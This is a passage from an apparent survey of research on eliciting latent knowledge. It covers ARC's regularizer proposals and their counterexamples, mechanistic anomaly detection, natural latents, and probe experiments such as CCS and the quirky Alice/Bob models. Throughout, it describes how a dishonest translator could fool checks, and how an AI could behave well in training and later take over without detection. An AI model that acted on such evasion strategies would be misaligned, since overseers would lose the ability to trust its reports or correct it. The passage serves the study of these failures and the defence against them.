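One candidate for what makes a translation correct is the internal state's causal role, meaning what causes the state and what it causes in turn. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers uses causal role to explain what it takes to attribute a belief to a network. He wants to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true, wanting it to be true or being 80% confident that it is. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition, such as "the diamond is gone", could be a forecast, a goal or an assumption made for the sake of argument.

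Quine's linguist could use only behaviour as evidence. Chalmers prefers the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 version of the task, which is to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about them. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but researchers can have nearly all the corresponding facts about a network, including its weights and activations. To avoid arguments about whether networks have minds, Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees.

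Many theories of mental content rely on an information condition, a use condition, or both. A state meets the information condition for representing X if it correlates with X in the relevant circumstances, such as those of training. It meets the use condition if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither condition is enough alone. The Othello experiments tested the information condition with probes and the use condition by editing activations.

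Showing that a model uses an internal state, without showing that the state carries the relevant information, can also mislead. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method had apparently not found a robust representation of the proposition.

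In the SmartVault, the use condition could distinguish a feature for "the diamond is there" from one for "the diamond is on screen", even though the two look identical on ordinary days. Switching off the first should remove the diamond from the predicted footage if the camera is live, but change nothing if the camera is playing a recording. Switching off the second should remove the diamond in both cases.

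Researchers would have to find the two features before they could run this test, and a messy predictor may not have them. Chalmers adds that training a probe requires knowing which propositions are true, which is easy in Othello and much harder in realistic settings. On a popular view, what a state represents also depends partly on its surroundings, so "water" would refer to a different substance on a planet where something else filled the lakes. An interpreter would then need facts about the environment too, or would have to settle for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

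### Locating a concept by its effects

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* tries to turn causal role into a procedure. In its example, scientists who know nothing about cells have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps, but it does so on 0.01%. The scientists guess that something travels between the sensors, and call it a glider. They also train a model that predicts the readings well. Internally, the model fills a grid with live and dead cells at random, simulates 1,000 steps and reports what the sensors would record.

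The scientists try to explain the excess in terms of the model's own computation. The main explanation is that the starting grid sometimes contains the five cells of a glider, nothing gets in its way, and the glider passes A and then B. To decide whether a new pair of readings came from a glider, they check whether those events happened in the simulation, without having to recognise the five cells themselves.

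This version fails if the glider comes from a glider gun, a pattern that repeatedly emits gliders. The explanation began with a glider in the starting grid, so the method would flag the gun's gliders as anomalies. ARC therefore suggests looking for the latest common cause of both readings, which would be the glider as it reaches A, wherever it came from. Two separate gliders that each hit one sensor would not count as a common cause. The rival mapping from earlier would also fail, because a pattern that appears 40 steps later cannot have caused A to fire.

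The same approach might distinguish a real strawberry from a convincing fake by checking whether the redness, the seeds and the flavour have their normal common cause. ARC was not sure it could make the idea of a latest common cause precise enough to work. Without a precise definition, the method detects anything unusual, which could still be useful but would not solve ELK.

### Simplicity and recognition

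Preferring simpler translators would exclude most of the interpretations that logic allows, since a translator needs instructions to invent a new one for every case. This preference gives less protection against a human simulator. In the Game of Life, an object's entry in the table grows in proportion to its number of cells, while the people's rules for how it behaves grow more slowly. For very large objects, the human simulator could be simpler than the translator that uses the table, and a penalty on complexity would then favour the simulator.

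Christiano and colleagues also hoped that people would recognise the right correspondence once they had it, as in their story about aliens who hand us the code of our own universe. This reply depends on one correspondence standing out from the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give that idea some support in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. If they are right, researchers could reject an interpretation invented to vindicate the teacher because it explains the network poorly.

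*Can ELK be brute forced*, a 2026 post, compares translation to deriving Newtonian mechanics from general relativity. With unlimited computing power, one might formalise human physics and prove that the predictor's model reduces to it under normal conditions. The proof would show which parts of the model correspond to which parts of human physics. The post argues that a canonical mapping should exist, because if several were equally good, human physics would not be grounded in anything.

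The rival glider mapping is a problem for this argument. In empty space, the later pattern obeys the same laws of motion as the glider, so a reduction that holds only under normal conditions could use either. The two mappings give different results under abnormal conditions, such as tampering. *Can ELK be brute forced* itself raises other problems: the predictor might mix high-level and low-level variables, use several models of physics at once, or rely on heuristics instead of laws.

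### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which a translation must exist, whatever concepts the other party uses. They start from another of Quine's points, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. In practice, though, concepts seem to converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word.

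Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂. These might be two distant parts of the world, or the same place at different times. Each agent explains them with a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
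- Redundancy: each observable is enough to determine Λ by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas is approximately natural. Any reasonably large region of the gas is enough to determine it, and given the temperature, the details of one region carry almost no information about those of a region far enough away.

If Alice's latent Λᴬ is natural and Bob's latent Λᴮ satisfies mediation, then Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ. Λᴬ can be read from either observable, so it is information the two observables share. All the information they share goes through Λᴮ, so Λᴮ must determine Λᴬ.

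Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. A guarantee for Alice that covers every choice Bob could make therefore requires X₁ to determine her latent. By the same argument, X₂ must also determine it, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

Let Alice be a person and Bob the predictor. If her concept is natural over some observables, and the predictor's variables fully explain how those observables are related, then her concept is a function of those variables, even if none of them looks familiar. This gives a reason to expect a conversion to exist, which partly fills the gap that ARC admitted. But the function could be extremely complicated, and the theorem provides no way to find it. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that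 each observable alone determines with certainty, and that leaves the observables independent once it is known.

Real concepts will meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy, the uncertainty that remains on average. With two observables, if mediation holds to within ε₁ and redundancy to within ε₂, Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals the recorded median, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty. By the bound above, the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

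However, an average can hide rare cases. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the diamond has been stolen and two cameras are showing a perfect fake. Neither camera's footage reveals whether the diamond is there, but because theft is so unlikely, the uncertainty is only about 0.011 bits. If mediation holds exactly, the bound allows twice that much uncertainty to remain given the predictor's variables, so variables with no information about the theft, which leave 0.011 bits, would satisfy the guarantee. Observables other than the footage might make the diamond's presence properly natural, but then the people and the predictor would have to agree about those observables.

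*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that the guarantee can fail if the agents' predictions match only approximately. Suppose Alice is almost certain that X₂ is a copy of X₁, a random string of a million bits, while Bob is almost certain that the two strings are independent. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole shared string, and Bob's is a constant that contains no information. In ELK, some disagreement between people and the predictor is likely, because people want the predictor partly for forecasts they could not make themselves.

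*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers a partial fix. If a latent over a mixture of models stays natural when the models' weights change, it is approximately natural for each model separately. Neither latent in the million-bit example would pass this test, because with equal weights on the two views, the shared string is no longer redundant and the constant no longer explains why the strings so often match.

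## Penalties meant to favour honest translation

Even if a correct translation exists, training still has to find it instead of a human simulator that gives the same answers in every labelled case. Christiano and colleagues tried to arrange this with a regularizer, a penalty that depends on the translator's parameters and computation as well as its answers:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty

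The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. ARC assumes labels without errors, so the direct translator and the human simulator have the same question-answering loss, and the one with the lower penalty has the lower total loss for any positive λ. If the labels contain errors, λ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the simulator's advantage from matching them. In the earlier example with 10 wrong labels in 10,000, the simulator's average loss is lower by 0.001 if each disagreement with a label adds 1 to the loss. If its penalty is higher by 0.5, the direct translator has the lower total loss only when λ is above 0.002. A much larger λ would be risky, because wrong answers that reduce the penalty could then lower the total loss.

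The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not apply to these proposals, because the penalties depend on more than the translator's behaviour. To defeat a penalty, the breaker must describe a plausible predictor for which the human simulator receives a lower penalty than the direct translator.

### Complexity

A human simulator needs a description of the entire human net, including how its concepts affect one another, and a procedure for inference. A direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. The direct translator therefore seems simpler, so ARC considered penalising complexity. Standard methods include weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero, and early stopping, which ends training before the network can fit a very complicated function.

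A penalty on description length can favour the human simulator over the direct translator when the predictor is very large. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, whatever the predictor is like, and the direct translator takes 10 bits for each node in the predictor's net. The two descriptions are equally long when the predictor has 1,000,000 / 10 = 100,000 nodes. With 20,000 nodes, the direct translator takes 200,000 bits, so the penalty favours it. With 5 million nodes, it takes 50 million bits, 50 times as many as the simulator, so the penalty favours the simulator.

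ARC also considered training a separate translator for each narrow kind of question, or even for a single question. The direct translator would then need to define only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the rest of the human net to answer well. If the direct translator then needed only 0.01 bits per node, the penalty would start to favour the simulator at 100 million nodes instead of 100,000. Narrower questions therefore let the penalty work for larger predictors, but above some size it still favours the simulator.

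ARC uses the question of how many people are in a room to show why translation might keep getting longer. A predictor might model the room as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields, and each more detailed model adds another layer between its variables and the concept of a person. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is not very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. It is also pessimistic to assume that each node adds a fixed amount to the translation, since a translator that could apply one rule to many similar nodes would add less. But they think translation could already be complicated for existing networks, whose inner workings are hard to describe for other reasons.

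### Computation time

A human simulator has to run inference in the human net to answer even one question, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. A penalty or cap on computation time might therefore favour translation. Large predictors are a problem for this approach too. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question might require looking at a great many of them, which takes a long time even if each lookup is fast.

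However, the amount of computation the simulator needs may also grow. The simulator that ARC's attempts at better labels failed to rule out does as much inference in the human net as it can, and some inference problems are extremely hard. A direct translator can reuse the predictor's results instead of starting from scratch, and this advantage might increase as predictors get bigger.

ARC's counterexample is a training set in which the inference is never very hard. The simulator then needs a fixed amount of computation, while the direct translator needs more as the predictor grows. Adding hard problems does not necessarily help. If the footage shows an encrypted message, a simulator cannot decode it, but the predictor's state may not contain the meaning either, so the direct translator has no advantage. The training set would need questions that are hard to answer by inference in the human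 net, easy to answer from the predictor's state, and still possible for people to label correctly. ARC could not rule out such a training set, and considered this penalty much more promising than the one on complexity.

### Reading the predictor before it finishes

A human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, whereas a direct translator can use the variables that represent the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. ARC calls the later variables "downstream". It proposed letting the translator choose which activations to read, and penalising it for all the computation the predictor needs to produce them. The penalty would also cover the translator's own computation, because otherwise the translator could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat all the work itself.

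Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips where the camera can see it. The predictor uses 60 units of computation to work out that the thief takes the diamond, and 100 to work out the whole video, including the rip. The direct translator can answer "the diamond is gone" after 60 units, but the human simulator needs all 100, because a person's belief depends on whether any clue appears by the end of the video.

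A more careful robber defeats this penalty. He first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and leaves no clue that a person could notice. He will then steal the diamond only if he can do it undetected. Suppose the predictor works out the tampering after 30 units and the theft after 60. At 30 units it can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will steal it.

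A dishonest translator can take advantage of this by looking for an argument either that the diamond will be in the room or that people will believe it is. As soon as it finds one, it stops and says the diamond is safe. With the careful robber, it stops at 30 units and gives the wrong answer. In training, people label only cases they understand, so their beliefs are correct and both arguments lead to the right answer. If the argument about belief is ever quicker to find, the dishonest translator gets a lower penalty than one that looks only for the argument about the diamond. Searching for such arguments also takes computation, but when each further step of the predictor requires a great deal of it, even a small chance of stopping early can justify the search.

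### Working with too many predictors

A direct translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might detect the diamond by checking whether the 38th node equals the 187th, which would give nonsense if another predictor used those nodes for something else. A human simulator reads only the nodes that represent the actions and the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty of

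log(number of predictors the translator works well with)

"Works well" means roughly that a person finds the answers plausible given the predicted footage. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 0 for a translator that works well with only one predictor and 1,000 for one that works well with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ predictors.

A human simulator can avoid the penalty by memorising a description of the intended predictor. It simulates a human when attached to that predictor and gives nonsensical answers when attached to any other, so it works with exactly one predictor and incurs no penalty. Checking which predictor it is attached to takes little computation, so the penalty can work only if memorising the predictor makes the simulator too complex.

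Whether it does depends on how compactly the predictor can be described. Using the same invented figures for complexity, suppose a predictor has a million nodes that all follow the same few physical laws, so that 5,000 bits describe it completely. The simulator with its memorised description takes 1,005,000 bits, while direct translation, at 10 bits per node, takes 10 million. If the predictor instead takes 50 million bits to describe, the simulator takes 51 million and direct translation is simpler. ARC saw significant promise in this second situation, where the translator is much less complex than the predictor, and thought it was probably typical.

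### Consistency across inputs

People can also compare a translator's answers on different inputs, and ARC proposed penalising two patterns this might reveal. The translator might report a fake feed that has a visible glitch but not a nearly identical one without the glitch. More subtly, its answers might be correlated in ways that would be strange in the real world but make sense if it is reasoning in a different model from the predictor's.

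Requiring answers to be consistent across inputs makes simulation harder, because an ordinary human simulator processes each input separately. If training compares randomly chosen sets of inputs, the simulator cannot determine which other answers it has to match, and the number of possible combinations is exponentially large. Honest answers might then require the least computation.

The breaker replies that a translator could learn to look consistent instead of being honest. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to do this always exists. Otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth, whereas people usually need something more to choose between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before. How hard it is to invent a consistent story depends mostly on the human net, so for a sufficiently complicated predictor, inventing one could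 again be easier than translating.

ARC calls this argument "very far from watertight" and thinks it quite possible that some consistency check gives direct translation a large advantage. Researchers have since used consistency in a simpler way to train probes on language models.

### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outside proposals for ELK. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome, in ARC's judgment, all the counterexamples ARC had already listed. It did not have to solve ELK, and ARC describes a counterexample to every family of winning proposals. Most entrants had arrived at approaches ARC had already considered. ARC also admitted that it made many fuzzy judgment calls and that its standards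 shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a translator for being useful to a second model, such as one that tries to guess the predictor's activations. Others proposed rewarding translators whose answers vary when the footage stays the same, since an ordinary human simulator's answers don't vary in this way. These proposals earned only honourable mentions, because a simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations a person would consider possible given the footage.

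One prize-winning strategy was to compress the predictor's state before the translator receives it, keeping enough information to answer a large set of questions but too little for another model to reconstruct the footage. Without the footage, a human simulator would have trouble working out what a person would believe. In ARC's counterexample, the compressor itself does the simulation. It calculates how likely a person would consider each possible set of answers, and uses those probabilities to encode the state as briefly as possible. The resulting code preserves people's mistakes, yet it can be shorter than one that supports direct translation because it discards everything in the predictor that means nothing to people.

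ARC was not sure such a compressor could run in practice, because the simplest version would have to list every possible world. ARC expected the best practical compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

Abram Demski won a prize for a strategy that uses the translator to define changes to the predictor. People choose a hypothetical, such as "What if the diamond were not on the pedestal?" A search then finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the translator answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is there. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed variables, the translator answers further questions, and people judge whether the answers make sense together. If the translator reads the variables that represent the diamond, changing them should have sensible consequences.

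A dishonest translator can pass this test by treating one part of the predictor's computation as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the translator simulates a human. When the search has altered the signal, the translator treats the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical and simulates a person who answers as if the hypothetical were true. Changing the signal can be much easier than changing everything about the diamond's location, so the search changes the signal instead.

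This trick would be harder if each answer had to depend on a small, fixed group of variables. But ARC imagines a predictor that adds sentences about the world to a list as it notices things. The sentence about the diamond might be anywhere on the list, so a translator restricted to fixed places could not find it. The same predictor is a counterexample to penalties on abrupt changes in the translator's answers, because adding "not" to a sentence changes the predictor's state only slightly but reverses the sentence's meaning.

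Another group of winners proposed training a sequence of translators for increasingly powerful predictors, and penalising the complexity of each update instead of the whole translator. This might work because extending a direct translator can be much simpler than replacing it with a human simulator. For a predictor with 20,000 nodes, direct translation takes 200,000 bits and is simpler than simulation. If the next predictor has 1,000 more nodes, extending the direct translator takes 10,000 bits, while switching to a human simulator takes 1,000,000. If every step is this small, extending the direct translator remains the simpler update even after the predictor passes 100,000 nodes. ARC compares this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because that requires only small updates.

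The hope fails if the predictor develops a completely different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor that tracked gliders might begin to track individual cells as well, and average the two forecasts. At first it might give the new method a weight of only 1%, so the predictor's output would hardly change. But the direct translator would need a new dictionary for the cells. If that dictionary takes 50 million bits, adding a human simulator for the new method takes fewer, and the resulting translator is honest or dishonest about a fact depending on how the predictor represents it.

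The contest also produced a proposal to make honesty useful to the predictor itself. The predictor would describe the situation in human terms to another AI, which would do inference in the human net and return the results. An honest description might save the predictor some work, but the predictor could get more help by describing a fictional room with a computer in the corner running whatever calculation it needs. The other AI would have to do the calculation to work out what happens next in the room, and its picture of the world would have almost no connection to the real vault.

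### Comparing the reasons for an output

The 2021 report's top candidate solution was to examine why a translator's answers are consistent. On 25 November 2022, the Alignment Research Center announced that it had shifted almost entirely to this approach. It called the general problem mechanistic anomaly detection, which means detecting when a model produces a familiar kind of output for an unfamiliar reason.

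This method looks for something unusual in how the model processes an input, even when the input looks normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Let f(x) measure the behaviour of interest on input x, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let E[f] be the average of f over a trusted set of inputs. For a new input x*, the task is to find how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation in f on the trusted set.

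In the SmartVault, the trusted set would contain cases where the diamond appears safe because it is safe. In the predictions for those cases, millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it hardly changes over time. Researchers would look for an explanation of how the model's weights produce this very specific pattern, then check whether the explanation applies to each new plan. Suppose the explanation is that the cameras keep recording light from the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage looks the same, but the explanation no longer applies.

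ARC looks for heuristic explanations, which are weaker than proofs, because it does not expect anyone to be able to prove that a complicated network will represent a diamond as a lasting object. One kind of heuristic explanation estimates how a computation will behave by assuming that its parts are independent, and revises the estimate when someone finds a reason why they are related. In 2022 ARC still had no adequate definition of an explanation, and about a third of its research went into finding one.

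The method also has to work when the trusted set contains a little undetected tampering. Alignment Research Center proposes choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of cases due to bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour might then be the complete set of good ones. If at least one such set fails to explain a new case, the method flags the case. The following invented figures show how this would work with two training sets:

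| Why the diamond appears safe | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 99.5% |
| A defence stops the thief | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Let ε be 1%. In set A, reasons that add up to 99% must include both the absence of thieves and a successful defence. The method therefore accepts a new case of successful defence and flags a case of tampering. In set B, the absence of thieves is enough by itself to pass 99%, so the method flags a successful defence along with the tampering. Reducing ε to 0.2% would fix this. But if the training set contained no attempted thefts at all, no choice of ε would help, and the system would flag a clever new defence just as it flags a fake feed.

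Such false alarms may be tolerable if the aim is to catch an AI that behaves well in training and turns on its owners later, because people can shut the system down and investigate. They are more serious for ELK, since the owner wants the vault to defend the diamond in ways nobody has seen before. ARC suggests using the common-cause idea from the glider example. The diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of a camera. After a successful defence, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there, whereas a thief has to fool each one separately. ARC mostly set the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

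In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended three posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, to readers interested in the objections to ARC's plans. One difficulty is deciding what counts as the same reason. An AI that behaves well in training only to gain power later may betray its owners for the same reason. A broad definition would miss the betrayal, but a narrow one might flag every new type of drill a thief brings to the vault.

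Researchers can test some versions of the idea on existing models. ARC suggested testing on models with backdoors, hidden triggers that cause a model to misbehave, because the experimenter knows which outputs come from the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tested many detectors on models trained to answer differently in certain contexts. Some detectors distinguished normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers concluded that the methods might be useful when little is at stake, but needed improvement for high-stakes uses.

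*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) avoids the need for an explicit explanation by using influence functions, which estimate how much a model's outputs on two examples depend on the same parameters. A defender with the trained model and a set of trusted examples checks whether a new output depends on the same learned mechanisms as the outputs on the trusted examples. This gives a way to measure whether outputs have the same "reason", although two outputs could share most of their mechanisms and still differ in the one step that matters.

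### Where ARC's work stood in 2026

By late 2025 ARC had a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes trying to predict the behaviour of neural networks more efficiently than by running them on random inputs. Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of including such an input. An estimate based on the model's weights might reveal the risk without anyone finding an example.

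*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) sets out ARC's plan as of June 2026. Researchers would monitor training to detect new structure in the model, use that structure to improve an estimate of how often the model will behave catastrophically, and train the model to lower the estimate. The plan depends on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which is that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some method of estimating from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture. ARC already has such a method for the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, on normally distributed random inputs. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, for checking whether outputs look good "for the right reasons".

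Translating the predictor's knowledge is optional only if the quantity being estimated already captures what people care about. In a discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This estimate should rise sharply when an AI starts trying to take over, but it would stay low if the AI could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. It would then accurately forecast what people would conclude, which is also what a human simulator does. Christiano accepts that ARC will eventually have to deal with this by referring to the causes of observations as well as the observations themselves. ARC has done little recent work on that problem because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

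ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks by its own demanding standard. Christiano thinks there is a less than 50% chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training it. There has been some conceptual progress, however. A researcher who had returned to ARC wrote in a comment on Matolcsi's post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that most of the questions the post raised had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025.

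### The 2021 estimates

Christiano estimated a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. In the 2021 report, he also gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. He and his co-authors were encouraged because several of their penalties seemed to handle the simplest counterexamples, and they were no longer sure the problem had any fundamental difficulty.

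A year later ARC had changed its main approach, but it was developing an idea from the original report and still could not define "explanation" precisely. That looks more like a change of priorities than the major progress Christiano had described. He had given a 75% chance that such progress would not happen, so this does not show that his forecast was bad.

The 50% estimate is harder to judge. ARC has not announced a worst-case solution, and the theorems of Friedl and colleagues do not rule one out. Christiano gives ARC's current plan a roughly 10% chance of success, but that figure also depends on how much time is left before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete, so it is not an update of the 50% estimate.

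## Simple readouts tested where the truth is known

ARC's counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it does. Experiments can measure this if the researchers know the right answers and withhold some of them during training. Most such experiments use a language model as the predictor and a probe as the readout. A probe is much simpler than a translator, but it can fail in the same way, by tracking something that only happened to match the truth in training.

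### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules, such as that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and that few other features inside a model would obey them.

The method turns each yes-no question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, which ends with the answer "Yes", and x⁻, which ends with "No". The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each. They subtract the average activation for "Yes" texts from every "Yes" text and do the same for "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability p of being true. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over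 all the pairs:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet that condition, so the confidence term penalises cases where both probabilities are far from zero.

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. A probe that gives both texts 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and one that gives both 0.9 has a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. To answer the question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives "yes" a probability of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

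A probe that gave the "Yes" text 0.2 and the "No" text 0.9 would also have a loss of 0.05. The loss therefore cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test data. This requires labels, but they also described a way to choose without them.

The experiments covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model that had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS got 71.2% of answers right, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained on correct labels got 83.7%, so the activations contained much relevant information that CCS missed.

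In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is some evidence that knowledge survives when the output goes wrong, but the unusual format may have confused UnifiedQA more than the falsehoods did. Most of the other models hardly reacted to the wrong answers, and a series of correct answers affected behaviour in much the same way. Burns and colleagues also had no actively lying model to test.

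### Other features with the same loss

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. A probe can achieve the best possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has more than ten words. If the question has the property, the probe gives the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0. If it doesn't, the probe does the reverse. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the probe's "answers" only indicate whether the question has more than ten words.

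They also proved that any probe has rivals with the same loss, using a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. Replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p for any chosen set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions but leaves this loss unchanged. This is a concrete case of the "cheap truth" objection.

The theorems do not show that a linear probe can express these rivals, or that training will find them. To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, could tell "Banana" from "Shed" 100% of the time.

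The other distractions were more realistic. In one experiment, each prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and her opinion was again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the model had to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer when the text was about a company but did well on other topics.

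A probe that reports Alice's opinion instead of the facts would be a simple human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues caution that they don't know whether the probes track her beliefs. In the film experiment, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word at the end of the text matches the word Alice used. A probe could not do this in the companies experiment, because Alice had not yet given an opinion on the text, but it could have reversed its answer whenever it detected a company.

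The logical rules also seem to have contributed little to the original success of CCS. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, does not use those rules. It gave answers similar to those of CCS when applied to the differences between paired activations, and it had scored 70.1% in the tests by Burns and colleagues. Adding more rules may not help, because representing what different groups and individuals believe is useful for predicting internet text, and one person's beliefs are roughly consistent too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that methods with stricter rules could still find a simulated person's beliefs instead of the model's knowledge.

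### Models trained to err on cue

A few reliable labels might identify the truth where logic cannot. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested this with 12 datasets and 96 models deliberately made unreliable. Each "quirky" model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers trained probes on easy questions from Alice prompts and tested them on hard questions from Bob prompts, where the model's own answers were wrong.

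They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two contexts a probe closed. For example, if a model's output scores 1.0 with Alice and 0.2 with Bob, a probe that scores 0.8 with Bob closes (0.8 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 75% of the gap.

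The best method, a probe trained with labels on pairs of "true" and "false" texts, recovered 89% of the gap when only the name changed, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those in training. CCS recovered 54% when trained on the easy, truthful cases, but only 15% when trained on all the data. The drop fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding, because Bob's prompts add other prominent features, such as what Bob would answer.

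Probes on the middle layers usually gave the right answer regardless of the model's output. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduced the experiments on recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time.

These results are encouraging for the simple strategy of training on cases that people can label. But each model had to give correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, so it still needed to compute them. It could learn Bob's answers by distorting the correct answer late in the network. A model that had picked up a false belief from its training data might not compute the correct answer at all, in which case a probe could not recover it.

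### A diamond made of code

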